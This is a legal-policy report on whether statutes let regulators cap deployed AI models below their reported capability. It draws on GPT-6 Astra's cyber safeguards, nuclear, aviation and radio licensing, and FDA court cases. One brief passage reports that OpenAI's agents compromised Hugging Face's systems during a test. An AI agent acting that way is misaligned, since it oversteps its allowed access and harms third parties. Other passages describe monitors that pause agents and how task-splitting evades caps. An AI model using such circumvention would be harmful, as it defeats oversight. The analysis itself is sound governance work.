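# Statutory authority to limit deployed AI systems below their certified capability

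## What a capability evaluation certifies and what an operating limit restricts

An operating limit, or cap, is a binding restriction on who may use a system's capability, how much of it they may use, for what purpose, where or for how long. Such limits are common in other fields. A nuclear reactor runs at or below the power its licence allows, and a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour may not do so on most public roads. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice has so far been mostly private. A developer tests its own model, publishes what the model can do and decides how much of that capability customers will get. A public authority would need a legal power to take over that last decision.

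OpenAI set such a limit itself when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Two days later OpenAI released the model with safeguards that block most requests to write exploits. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

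According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra operates well below its full capability, fully completing only 3.5% of requests in OpenAI's broadest cyber test.

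OpenAI chose these limits. Chief executive Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the Trump administration reviewed the model before release, under a voluntary framework that can give officials access for up to 30 days. Axios did not report that officials attached any conditions. What law would let a regulator stop OpenAI from giving every customer the testers' version?

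### What a developer-run evaluation reports

In a developer-run evaluation, the company that built the system designs the test, runs it and reports the results. These results record what one set-up achieved on particular tasks. OpenAI's strongest evidence for the Critical level came from laboratory trials on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a task in parallel. They watched for safety and gave no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working chain of exploits, but the experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the commercial product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

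Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's test of attacks on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of trials do not contradict each other, because they used different targets. But the definition of Critical depends on the word "hardened", and OpenAI had to judge whether its evidence was good enough because no test measures the level directly.

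The results also depend on elicitation, a tester's effort to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI calls its findings a lower bound because longer runs, more fine-tuning or different supporting software could reveal more capability. The tested set-up may also differ from the product on sale. The exploit-writing benchmark results in *Path to Astra* came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a configuration that ordinary customers do not have.

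The system card, the document that reports all this, is not a certificate in the legal sense. In law, a public authority or a body it has approved issues a certificate to attest that a product meets a set standard. The holder may then sell or operate the product, and the authority can usually withdraw the certificate. Astra's card has none of these features. OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran most of the tests. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The public text on safeguards summarises an internal report that holds further details, some of them potentially useful to attackers. OpenAI also revised the card on three dates in September, once to correct health-benchmark scores after it found a misconfigured test, and announced no outside approval for the changes. Prompt correction is good practice,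 but the holder of a legal certificate cannot amend it alone.

No US authority issues certificates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. For these models, "certified capability" here means the level of capability that the developer reports from its evaluation and that a licence, filing or release decision relies on. A regulator could still treat a system card as evidence, and if the model runs only on its developer's servers, the regulator may have little other evidence to start from.

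### Kinds of operating limit

The set-up of the browser trial is a guide to what a cap could restrict, because a rule could hold back almost anything that OpenAI gave the model. The main kinds are these:

- Class of user: OpenAI opens advanced cyber work to selected testers and applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it rates as higher risk. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to confine an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at first, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
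- Type of request: for users outside its trusted-access programme, OpenAI blocks vulnerability research by agents at scale and the development of chained exploits.
- Access to tools: after OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI tightened isolation and network controls around its training systems. A regulator could likewise require a deployed agent to work without internet access.
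- Length of unsupervised run: OpenAI's monitor can pause an agent's task when it detects possible unauthorised action. As Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action, while a task that runs through the programming interface stops. A regulator could set a fixed interval instead, such as a person's approval every eight hours.
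- Number of parallel agents: the browser trial allowed 64 subagents, and a rule could allow eight.
- Computing power per task: in one of its exploit benchmarks OpenAI capped the number of tokens, the units of text a model produces, and left the clock time open. A cap on a commercial service could work the same way.
- Speed or area: a permit could hold an automated vehicle to 50 kilometres an hour or to the streets of one city, even if the manufacturer's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it says the vehicle can drive safely) is wider.

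Some of these limits would work better than others. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. A cap on computing power per task would not have lowered that score, although OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated it. Numerical caps also become outdated quickly. On a reverse-engineering benchmark, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens. If a regulator had set a token limit to suit Sol, the older model, it would have been far too loose for Astra.

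Users can get around limits on time and on the number of agents by splitting up a task. An approval every eight hours would have interrupted the browser trial three times before its first success, but a user who could save the work and start a new session would lose little progress. OpenAI's threat model covers users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products. These limits therefore also need a rule for which tasks count together. Limits by user or by request are only as good as the identity checks and safeguards they depend on, such as classifiers, which are programs that recognise and block certain requests.

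### Limits, permissions and orders

Legislatures have other tools that resemble operating limits but work differently. An operating limit lets a system stay in use, unlike a ban. A recall withdraws copies that customers already have, which is simple when the model runs on the developer's own servers and close to impossible once people have downloaded it. A disclosure duty informs the regulator and the public but does not change the product. A fine punishes the breach of some other rule, so it can help enforce a limit but cannot set one.

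A single statute may contain several of these. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, is an example. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day and, separately, a power for the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders that "suspend or restrict" a developer's activity. A suspension is a temporary ban, so an operating limit would have to come under "restrict".

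A licence is an authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A certificate is a formal statement that a product or person meets a standard, and it works like a licence where the law forbids operation without a certificate. Authorisation means either kind of permission. A condition is a requirement attached to a permission, and a holder who breaches it may face penalties or lose the permission. An order is a command to a named party, and it can bind a company that never applied for permission.

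The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agency procedure, defines "license" broadly enough to include certificates, approvals and registrations. What a permission is called therefore matters less than whether the company needs it. OpenAI needed no federal licence to release Astra, so a regulator could not cap the model through a licence condition. It would have to issue an order to OpenAI or a general rule for all such systems.

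### The need for a statute

Under either route, an agency has only the powers given to it by its enabling statute, the act of a legislature that creates and limits those powers. The US Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that a federal agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. Neither expertise nor an alarming evaluation gives an agency powers that its statute does not. An agency with power to collect reports on AI models cannot, on that basis alone, order a developer to switch off a function. The regulator needs statutory language that covers the company or product, the kind of risk and the particular remedy.

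As of September 2026, US federal law had no licence for frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act was still pending in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Proposals for such a licence go back to 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) set out what one might look like.

The president cannot supply the missing power by executive order, and President Trump has disclaimed any wish to do so. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models. Section 3(c), which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. That wording does not affect powers agencies already hold under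 other statutes. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the administration's later steps, including the export controls it applied to Anthropic's Mythos model ten days after the order, amount to a licensing regime in practice. That may be a fair political description, but each step still needs its own statutory basis unless it is only a request, which the company may refuse.

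### Licensing proposals and the choice of target

Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, compared three ways to make developers follow safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they thought would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could demand information, name offenders, fine them and shut them out of the market, but it would mostly act after a breach. Under licensing, a developer would need a licence before deploying a frontier model widely, and would keep it only while meeting the standards. They also considered requiring a licence to develop such models, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use their models internally first. One of their precedents, the special certificate and restrictions required for experimental aircraft in the United States, comes close to an operating limit.

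The same paper proposed that risk assessment results should determine how a developer releases a model. The outcomes ranged from unrestricted release, through release under safeguards, to no release. Under a licensing law, licence conditions would be the natural way to set out those safeguards.

The paper supports licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose excessive burdens, that regulation could entrench large companies, and that regulators might lack the expertise to resist industry influence. Astra's results strengthen the evidence of possible harm, but they do not settle whether other approaches are inadequate, since OpenAI restricted the model without being ordered to.

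As an alternative to licensing each model, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a statute should cover large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. They mainly object to defining a regulated model by the computing power used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. By then OpenAI had turned to a different method with its o1 model, which becomes more capable when given more computing time to work on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the California threshold.

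A statute could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities or not to disclose them. The objection is serious for any cap based on a developer-run evaluation, since the company that tests most thoroughly would face the strictest limit. Rules on uses also have drawbacks, because they reach a huge number of ordinary businesses and a model's users can seldom detect a fault that arose in training.

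The proposed alternative resembles bank supervision more than drug approval, because a bank's risk lies in how it operates from day to day, while a drug changes little once it is on the market. An illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The proposal does not specify what duties those developers should have.

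A spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but a regulator that wants to impose a cap must still say what the company has to restrict. If a model's ability depends on its tools, its helper agents and its computing time, a cap on "the model" is too vague to enforce. A workable cap would apply to a specific configuration, such as Astra with web access and 64 subagents for customers outside Daybreak Blue. A statute could cover OpenAI as a company and still let the regulator limit that one configuration, provided that Congress wrote that power into the text.

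## Conditions attached when a licence is granted

A regulator can most easily impose an operating limit when a company applies for permission, because the company may not start until the regulator decides. Suppose Congress required a licence for frontier models and OpenAI applied to deploy Astra. The regulator might want to approve Astra only if OpenAI's default safeguards against exploit-writing were made binding. It could do so under a conditions clause, a provision in the licensing statute that lets an agency attach terms to a permission. Without such a clause, the regulator would have to argue that its power to refuse a licence includes a power to grant a more limited one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has lost in court twice with versions of that argument, once about a drug and once about a medical device.

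### The wording of conditions clauses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 2133 of Title 42, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the Commission subject a licence to conditions that it establishes "by rule or regulation" to carry out the act. Section 2233 gives it a similar power over the terms of every licence under the act. The act's purposes are broad and include national defence and security as well as public health and safety. The reference to rules restricts how the Commission sets conditions, because each condition needs a general regulation behind it. The Commission has met that requirement with a regulation that lets it add the conditions and limitations it considers necessary to an individual licence.

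The act also limits an operator to the plant it described in its application. An applicant for an operating licence must state technical specifications, including the amount and kind of nuclear material, the place of use and the specific characteristics of the facility. These specifications become part of the licence under the U.S. Code, whose *Revocation of licenses* section allows the Commission to revoke the licence of an operator that departs from them. A similar rule for AI would bind a developer to the set-up in its application. If OpenAI applied to offer Astra with eight subagents, it could not later offer 64 without asking again.

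Congress once wrote a numerical cap into the act itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Temporary operating license* section, a utility awaiting the hearing on its full licence could ask to load fuel and run its reactor at up to 5% of rated full thermal power, then petition for staged increases. The Commission had to find that the plant met every legal requirement except the hearing, that there was reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public, and that a refusal would leave a finished plant waiting for its final licence. It also had to state the facts behind its findings, and a court could review the order. The authority to issue new licences of this kind expired at the end of 1983.

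This statute is a close precedent for licensing a machine below its certified capability, because it defined the permitted power as a fraction of the rated power. Engineers can state a reactor's full thermal power as one number, but an AI regulator has no single number that describes a model's capability in the same way.

Some clauses on licence conditions also limit the regulator. For reactors used in medical therapy, the U.S. Code's *Medical, industrial, and commercial licenses* section directs the Commission to impose the minimum amount of regulation consistent with security and public health. Under similar wording, an AI developer could challenge a cap as stricter than necessary even if the cap clearly made the model safer.

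Aviation law separates what an aircraft can do from what its operator may do with it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for manufacturing it and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), section 44704 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, allows the FAA to record on a type certificate a numerical specification of the essential factors in the aircraft's performance. A separate paragraph of the section allows it to include "terms required in the interest of safety". The recorded specification is what this report calls certified capability, and a term could be an operating limit.

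The word "terms" is broad. The 1958 statute had mentioned a certificate's duration and other "conditions, and limitations" and, for airworthiness certificates, the type of service in which an owner may use the aircraft. When Congress reorganised the law in 1994, the drafters cut those words as unnecessary because, according to their notes, "terms" already includes conditions and limitations. The FAA could therefore defend a limit on the purpose or length of use as well as one on speed. Each term must still serve safety, so the FAA could not use the clause to protect an airline from competition.

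The same section lets the FAA carry out the tests it considers necessary or require the applicant to do so. Since 2013 the FAA has also been able to certify a company to vouch for the compliance of aircraft and parts, and it may rely on that company's statements when it decides on certificates. The FAA "may" include safety terms in an ordinary type certificate, but it "shall" include them when it certifies one of these companies. An AI statute could use the same arrangement for developer-run evaluations. The regulator would accept a developer's results but would have to set limits on that developer.

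The statute governing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, has the most specific wording. Under section 303(c) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code (*Powers and duties of Commission*), the FCC determines "the power which each station shall use" and the times at which the station may operate. A station whose transmitter can put out 50 kilowatts may therefore be licensed for only five. Section 303(r) also gives the FCC a general power to prescribe the restrictions and conditions necessary to carry out the act.

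The U.S. Supreme Court set one limit on that general power in *Regents of the University System of Georgia v. Carroll* (1950). The FCC had renewed a station's licence on condition that the station give up a contract the FCC considered illegal. The other parties to the contract, who had taken no part in the FCC's proceedings, sued in a state court for the money due and won. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand because the FCC's terms for the station did not cancel what the station owed to others. A developer that had already promised a customer the full model could likewise have to obey an AI cap and still be liable to the customer, unless the statute or the contract dealt with the conflict.

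If Congress wrote an AI licensing law, it could list what the regulator may limit, as the FCC's statute does, or grant a general power to set safety terms, as the FAA's does. A list that named users, tools, running time and computing power would leave less to argue about in court. It would also go out of date sooner, because a new way of running a model might fall outside every item. A general power would last longer, but a court would have to decide what "safety" includes, as one did in the FDA's methadone case.

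### Conditions under the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act defines licensing to include the "limitation" and "conditioning" of a licence, alongside its grant, refusal and revocation (5 U.S.C. § 551(9)). This definition helps determine which procedures an agency must follow, but the power to impose conditions must come from another statute. Neighbouring definitions classify licensing as adjudication, the process by which an agency decides a particular case. An agency can therefore usually set a condition for one applicant without writing a rule for a whole industry, unless its own statute requires a rule, as the Atomic Energy Act does.

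Section 558(b) of the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* allows an agency to impose a sanction only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The act's definition of "sanction" includes a limitation or other condition that affects a person's freedom. An operating limit in a licence is such a condition, so the agency would have to find the authority for it in the licensing statute.

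The developer's consent cannot replace that authority, since a company cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. But consent can make a lawful condition hard to escape. In *Wentronics v. FCC* (1964), a company had accepted conditions on a construction permit to avoid a freeze that the FCC had lawfully placed on applications. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, ruled that the company could not keep the permit while rejecting its conditions. In *Idaho Microwave, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1965), the same court called that ruling persuasive but distinguished it on the facts, so the rule has limits. A developer that doubts the legality of a cap would be wise to contest it before accepting the licence.

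### Tests of what a condition may contain

An agency's power to attach conditions to a licence is limited. English courts have developed a three-part test for conditions on planning permission, the consent a landowner needs to build or to change how land is used. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, stated the test in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). A condition must serve a planning purpose and no ulterior one, it must fairly and reasonably relate to the development permitted, and it must not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

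The case shows that a condition can fail even when its aim is sensible. A company had permission to store synthetic rubber in two wartime aircraft hangars, on condition that it removed the buildings by the end of 1972. Clearing old hangars from the countryside was a proper planning purpose, but the condition failed because the permission was for a change in how the company used the buildings, and demolishing them had too little to do with that change.

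If a court applied the *Newbury* test to an AI licence, a cap on exploit requests would probably pass, because it serves security and relates to the licensed service. A requirement that OpenAI close an unrelated product would fail because it has no connection to that service, even if the closure would benefit the public. A cap designed to give a rival time to catch up would fail because of its purpose.

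The US Supreme Court has developed a stricter test in four cases about land:

- *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987): a couple wanted to build a larger house on the beach. The commission demanded that they let the public walk across their strip of sand, on the ground that the house would block the view from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus", or logical connection, because a path along the beach does nothing for people who can no longer see it from the road.
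- *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994): a shop owner wanted to expand, and the city demanded land for a public greenway and a cycle path. The Court accepted the connection with flooding and traffic, but it also required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the effects of the project. The city had to justify the demand for this particular site and had not done so.
- *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013): the Court applied both requirements to demands for money, and to cases in which an agency refuses a permit because the applicant will not agree to its demand.
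- *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024): a man had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420 to put up a manufactured home. The Court held that such a fee does not escape the test because a legislature set it.

These cases rest on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A permit gives an official leverage to obtain land or money without paying, and the test limits that leverage. The test therefore applies to demands that would be takings if the government made them directly. Most operating limits contain no such demand. A developer told to run eight subagents instead of 64, for example, gives the government no property. In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the Court declined to extend the proportionality test to a city's refusal to approve a building project, and noted that it had not applied the test beyond demands for property.

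Some conditions on an AI licence would come closer to the land cases. A regulator might demand a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or free computing time for public agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, but it allowed the government to require companies to disclose safety data when registering a pesticide if they knew the rules when they applied. Model weights would be much more valuable than test results, and it is unclear whether a court would allow a regulator to demand them under that ruling.

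A regulator has good reason to show that a licence condition is connected and proportionate to the risk it addresses, even where the Constitution does not require this. For example, a cap on unsupervised running time would be easier to defend if longer runs had led to more successful attacks in testing.

### Methadone and the meaning of "safe"

The case closest to a cap on a licensed AI model concerned methadone, a synthetic substitute for morphine. The FDA approved it in the 1950s for pain, coughs and the short-term detoxification of people addicted to heroin. It later allowed doctors to investigate the drug as a long-term maintenance treatment for addiction, and serious abuses in distribution followed. In December 1972 the FDA withdrew all existing approvals and set up a new scheme under which manufacturers could ship methadone only to approved treatment programmes, approved hospital pharmacies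 and, in some areas without such a hospital, selected community pharmacies. Methadone remained lawful and doctors could still prescribe it, but nearly all ordinary pharmacies could no longer dispense it.

The American Pharmaceutical Association, three pharmacists and a doctor sued. The FDA relied on a provision that required it to refuse a new drug unless tests showed the drug was safe under the conditions of use in its labelling. The agency argued that a drug is not safe if people are likely to divert it to misuse, and that its safety therefore depends partly on who handles it.

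In *American Pharmaceutical Association v. Weinberger* (1974), Judge John Pratt of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this reading. He took "safe" to mean safe when a patient uses the drug as intended. The only ground for refusal that mentioned controls dealt with manufacture, processing and packing, and he inferred that Congress had deliberately left out the later stages. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 had also made the Justice Department responsible for preventing diversion. That act had its own register of pharmacies and grounds for removing them, and the FDA's rule bypassed both.

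The FDA could have kept tight control of methadone by leaving it in experimental status. Pratt accepted that the agency may "severely restrict" the distribution of an investigational drug to genuine researchers and clinicians. But the FDA had chosen to end that status because it thought a purely experimental label was no longer warranted. An AI law with a research permit and a full licence could create the same problem. The regulator would have ample power to limit a model during its trial period but might lose that power on the day it approved general release.

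The D.C. Circuit affirmed in one sentence, on the basis of Pratt's opinion, in *American Pharmaceutical Association et al. v. David Mathews et al* (1976). Judge Carl McGowan agreed with the result, "not without great difficulty", but rejected two of Pratt's reasons, leaving only the argument based on the word "safe". He thought that a clause about factory controls revealed little about distribution, and he pointed out that the 1970 act expressly preserved the FDA's existing powers.

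McGowan took the FDA's position seriously. If the agency could not restrict distribution, it would have to withhold a valuable drug from patients or release one that people would probably misuse. The agency also said it had limited drugs to prescription sale under the same provision before Congress expressly allowed that in 1951, and it considered the methadone rule only a small extension of that practice.

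McGowan thought the two restrictions differed in kind. A prescription requirement protects people who want to use a drug medically, because they cannot weigh the clinical evidence without a doctor. The methadone rule did not improve doctors' judgement, and it targeted people with no medical purpose. If "safe" covered those people, the FDA could have built the whole system of registration, record-keeping and inspection in the Controlled Substances Act without asking Congress. He accepted that the agency might need power over distribution, but said it would have to make that case to Congress.

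This distinction would immediately matter to an AI regulator whose statute let it consider only whether a model was safe for its intended use. A limit that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files protects people who use the product as intended. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, by contrast, reserves exploit-writing for vetted defenders because other people would use it for attacks. The methadone rule restricted which pharmacies and treatment programmes could supply the drug for much the same reason. A licensing law would therefore need to name deliberate misuse by third parties as a risk that the regulator may consider.

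### Restricted distribution after the methadone case

In 1992 the FDA tried again with a general regulation, part of its programme for faster approval of drugs for serious illnesses. It covered effective drugs that doctors could use safely only under restrictions. The FDA could limit such a drug to certain facilities or to doctors with special training, or allow its supply only if a specified medical procedure was performed. The restrictions had to be in proportion to the drug's particular dangers. The agency used the rule in 1998 to approve thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

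The regulation was easier to defend legally than the methadone scheme because it concerned safe use by patients, which McGowan had accepted as the FDA's business. It was still open to challenge because Pratt had written that the agency could approve or refuse a drug but could not approve it for distribution through specified channels only, and Congress had not changed the statute on that point.

Congress gave the FDA this power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, 31 years after McGowan's opinion. Under 21 U.S.C. § 355-1, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy for a drug. If a drug is effective but would otherwise be too dangerous to approve, the strategy can include "elements to assure safe use". The FDA can require prescribers to have special training or certification and pharmacies to be certified. It can also restrict the drug to settings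 such as hospitals, require proof of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result, before each supply, and require that patients be monitored or entered in a register.

Several of these elements resemble limits that AI developers already impose voluntarily. Certifying prescribers is much like vetting security researchers, and monitoring patients is much like monitoring an agent's activity for signs of misuse. Congress also restricted the new power by requiring that the elements be commensurate with a specific serious risk listed in the drug's labelling and not unduly burden patients' access, particularly for patients who already struggle to get care. An AI statute with similar wording would require the regulator to consider the small firms and hospitals that need a model's defensive capabilities.

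### A ban on one use of a lawful device

The D.C. Circuit considered partial restrictions again in 2021. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom have blinded themselves or broken their own bones. To discourage such behaviour, it gave electric shocks to about a fifth of its patients, using a device it made itself. No other facility in the country used shocks for this purpose. In 2020 the FDA banned shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but left them lawful for other purposes, such as helping smokers to quit. A smoker usually controls the device and can stop when it hurts, which the Center's patients often could not do.

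According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's case note *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the FDA had never before tried to ban a device for one use while allowing others. The statute let the agency ban a dangerous device. A later provision, section 396 of Title 21, protected doctors' authority to prescribe or administer any "legally marketed device" for any condition.

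The D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021) struck down the rule by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle reasoned that the device was still legally marketed, because doctors could use it on smokers, and so the ban interfered with their authority. The FDA replied that a device is not legally marketed for a use that the agency has banned. Sentelle thought this reading would free the FDA from section 396 whenever it issued a ban. He also thought that "device" meant the physical object, whatever its uses, just as contact lenses are one device although they correct both short and long sight. And because the states traditionally regulate medicine, he would have required an explicit statement from Congress before letting a federal agency intervene. The majority did not consider the FDA's evidence of burns, panic and other injuries,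 because it held that the agency lacked the power to impose the ban regardless of that evidence.

The FDA also defended the rule as a restriction under section 360j(e), which allows the agency to restrict the sale, distribution or use of a device to prescription by a practitioner, or to other conditions that it sets by regulation. The court held that such a restriction is a condition under which a company may still sell the device, so a ban could not qualify. A clause like section 360j(e) would therefore be a better basis for an operating limit than a power to ban.

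Congress reversed the outcome in December 2022 by amending the statute to let the FDA ban a device for one or more intended uses. Under the amendment, a device banned for certain uses is not legally marketed for them. The FDA proposed the ban on shock devices again in March 2024. Congress took about a year and a half to make this correction, but three decades to pass an express statute on restricted distribution of drugs, so a regulator that depends on Congress to supply a missing power cannot know how long it will take.

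### Whether a power to refuse includes a power to approve for less

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, who dissented in the shock-device case, made a good argument for an implied power. Everyone agreed that the FDA could ban the device for all uses. He asked why Congress would make the agency ban a valuable use to stop a dangerous one, or allow the dangerous use to preserve the valuable one. A partial ban also interferes less with doctors and the states than a complete one. The FDA already regulated some devices by use. It put electrical head stimulators that the maker intended for depression in a stricter class than those intended for insomnia or anxiety. Srinivasan considered the FDA's reading permissible and would have deferred to it under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

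In *Nollan*, the Court wrote that a commission that could forbid a house because it spoiled the view could instead allow the house on conditions that protected the view, such as a height limit. By the same reasoning, a regulator that may refuse OpenAI a licence for Astra because of its cyber capability should be able to approve it with exploit requests blocked. OpenAI would be better off than under a refusal, customers would get most of the product, and the company could still turn the licence down.

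This argument is persuasive as policy, but as a reading of a statute it failed in both FDA cases, for different reasons. Pratt wrote that even if "safe" had covered diversion, the FDA could only have denied or withdrawn approval, because nothing in the statute allowed it to approve a drug on condition that sellers used specified channels. *Nollan* does not supply that authority, because California law already allowed the coastal commission to attach conditions, and the dispute was over whether the Constitution permitted the one it imposed.

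In the shock-device case, Sentelle relied on a specific prohibition. He wrote that a larger power does not include a smaller one when another rule forbids the smaller. His closest example was *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), under which the Attorney General may ban all uses of certain controlled substances but not particular uses that a state treats as legitimate medicine. Congress had likewise let doctors choose among a lawful device's uses.

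In practice, the power to impose conditions may also not always be smaller than the power to ban. A complete ban is so drastic that an agency seldom uses it, and Srinivasan himself counted only three device bans in 45 years. Conditions take less political effort, so an agency can impose many more of them. McGowan feared this when he warned that the FDA could have used one word to build an entire system of registration and inspection.

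Neither decision would settle a dispute over an AI statute. The shock-device ruling depends heavily on section 396, and an AI law might have no equivalent. Sentelle also conceded that the ban provision alone gave the FDA some support, since a risk can be reasonable for one use and unreasonable for another. The methadone ruling applies more broadly because it relied on what the statute left out, but that statute was a drug law with a detailed list of grounds for refusal. A developer could cite both rulings against an unwritten power to set a cap, and would have the stronger argument wherever Congress had allowed the regulator only to approve or refuse.

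A regulator in that position could still refuse a broad application and tell the developer which narrower one it would approve. The FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and Pratt saw nothing wrong with that. The statute determines whether the narrower description binds anyone. A reactor's specifications bind its operator because Congress made them part of the licence, while doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never approved. If OpenAI obtained a licence for Astra with exploit requests blocked and then unblocked them for every customer, the regulator could act only if the law prohibited running the model outside the approved description.

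## Lowering a limit after the licence has been granted

A regulator grants a licence based on what it knows at the time. If OpenAI held a licence for Astra and a later test showed that the model was more dangerous than its system card reported, the regulator would need the power to tighten the licence's terms while customers were using the model. Nuclear regulators in the United States have such a power and have used it for derating, which means lowering a licensed machine's permitted output below the approved level. The best-documented case began with an accusation that a company's own safety analysis was wrong.

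### Maine Yankee

Maine Yankee was a nuclear power station near Wiscasset, Maine. Its original licence of 1972 limited the heat output of the reactor core to 2,440 megawatts thermal. At the owner's request, regulators raised the limit to 2,630 in 1978 and to 2,700 in 1989. For six weeks in 1978, the plant was licensed for 2,630 but could run at no more than 2,560, because an advisory committee had not yet reviewed the last step of the increase.

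A plant's owner must show by calculation that emergency cooling would protect the core in an accident at the maximum licensed power, such as a small break in the cooling pipes. The cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Yankee Atomic Electric Company, the owner's agent, did this analysis for Maine Yankee with a computer program called RELAP5YA.

On 4 December 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received an allegation that Yankee Atomic's managers had misled it to obtain the second increase. They supposedly knew that, according to the program, the cooling system failed the requirements at both 2,630 and 2,700 megawatts. Yankee Atomic had also supposedly left the steam generators out of a calculation to hide the risk that pressure in an accident would exceed the design limit of the containment, the strong building around the reactor.

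A week later an NRC team spent four days at Yankee Atomic's headquarters in Massachusetts, while two State of Maine employees observed. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA in January 1989 on twelve conditions. Several required the owner to justify its settings and to test how the results changed with the size of the break. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order* of 3 January 1996, the owner had not supplied these justifications, and the version in use divided the reactor and the time steps differently from the version the NRC had reviewed. The owner therefore had not shown that the program could reliably calculate the peak temperature for every size of small break.

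The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later listed apparent violations, including a misapplied formula that made core cooling look better than it was. It also demanded that Yankee Atomic and a second firm explain why they should be allowed to continue doing such analyses. Halper (1996) reported in the *Maine Times* that, according to the NRC's acting inspector general, the plant's engineers had known the program was faulty and had not told the NRC. The inspector general also criticised the NRC's oversight. The NRC had granted the increase to 2,700 less than six months after setting the twelve conditions, and the failure came to light only after an accusation six years later.

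The NRC returned the limit to 2,440 megawatts thermal, the level in the original licence, rather than calculating the highest safe power. The allegation had not challenged that level, which did not depend on RELAP5YA. Approved methods had covered other kinds of accident at up to 2,700. An older small-break calculation, also by an approved method, had given a peak temperature of only 1,348°F at 2,630. Running at 2,440, or 90.37% of the licensed maximum, added a further margin for modelling errors.

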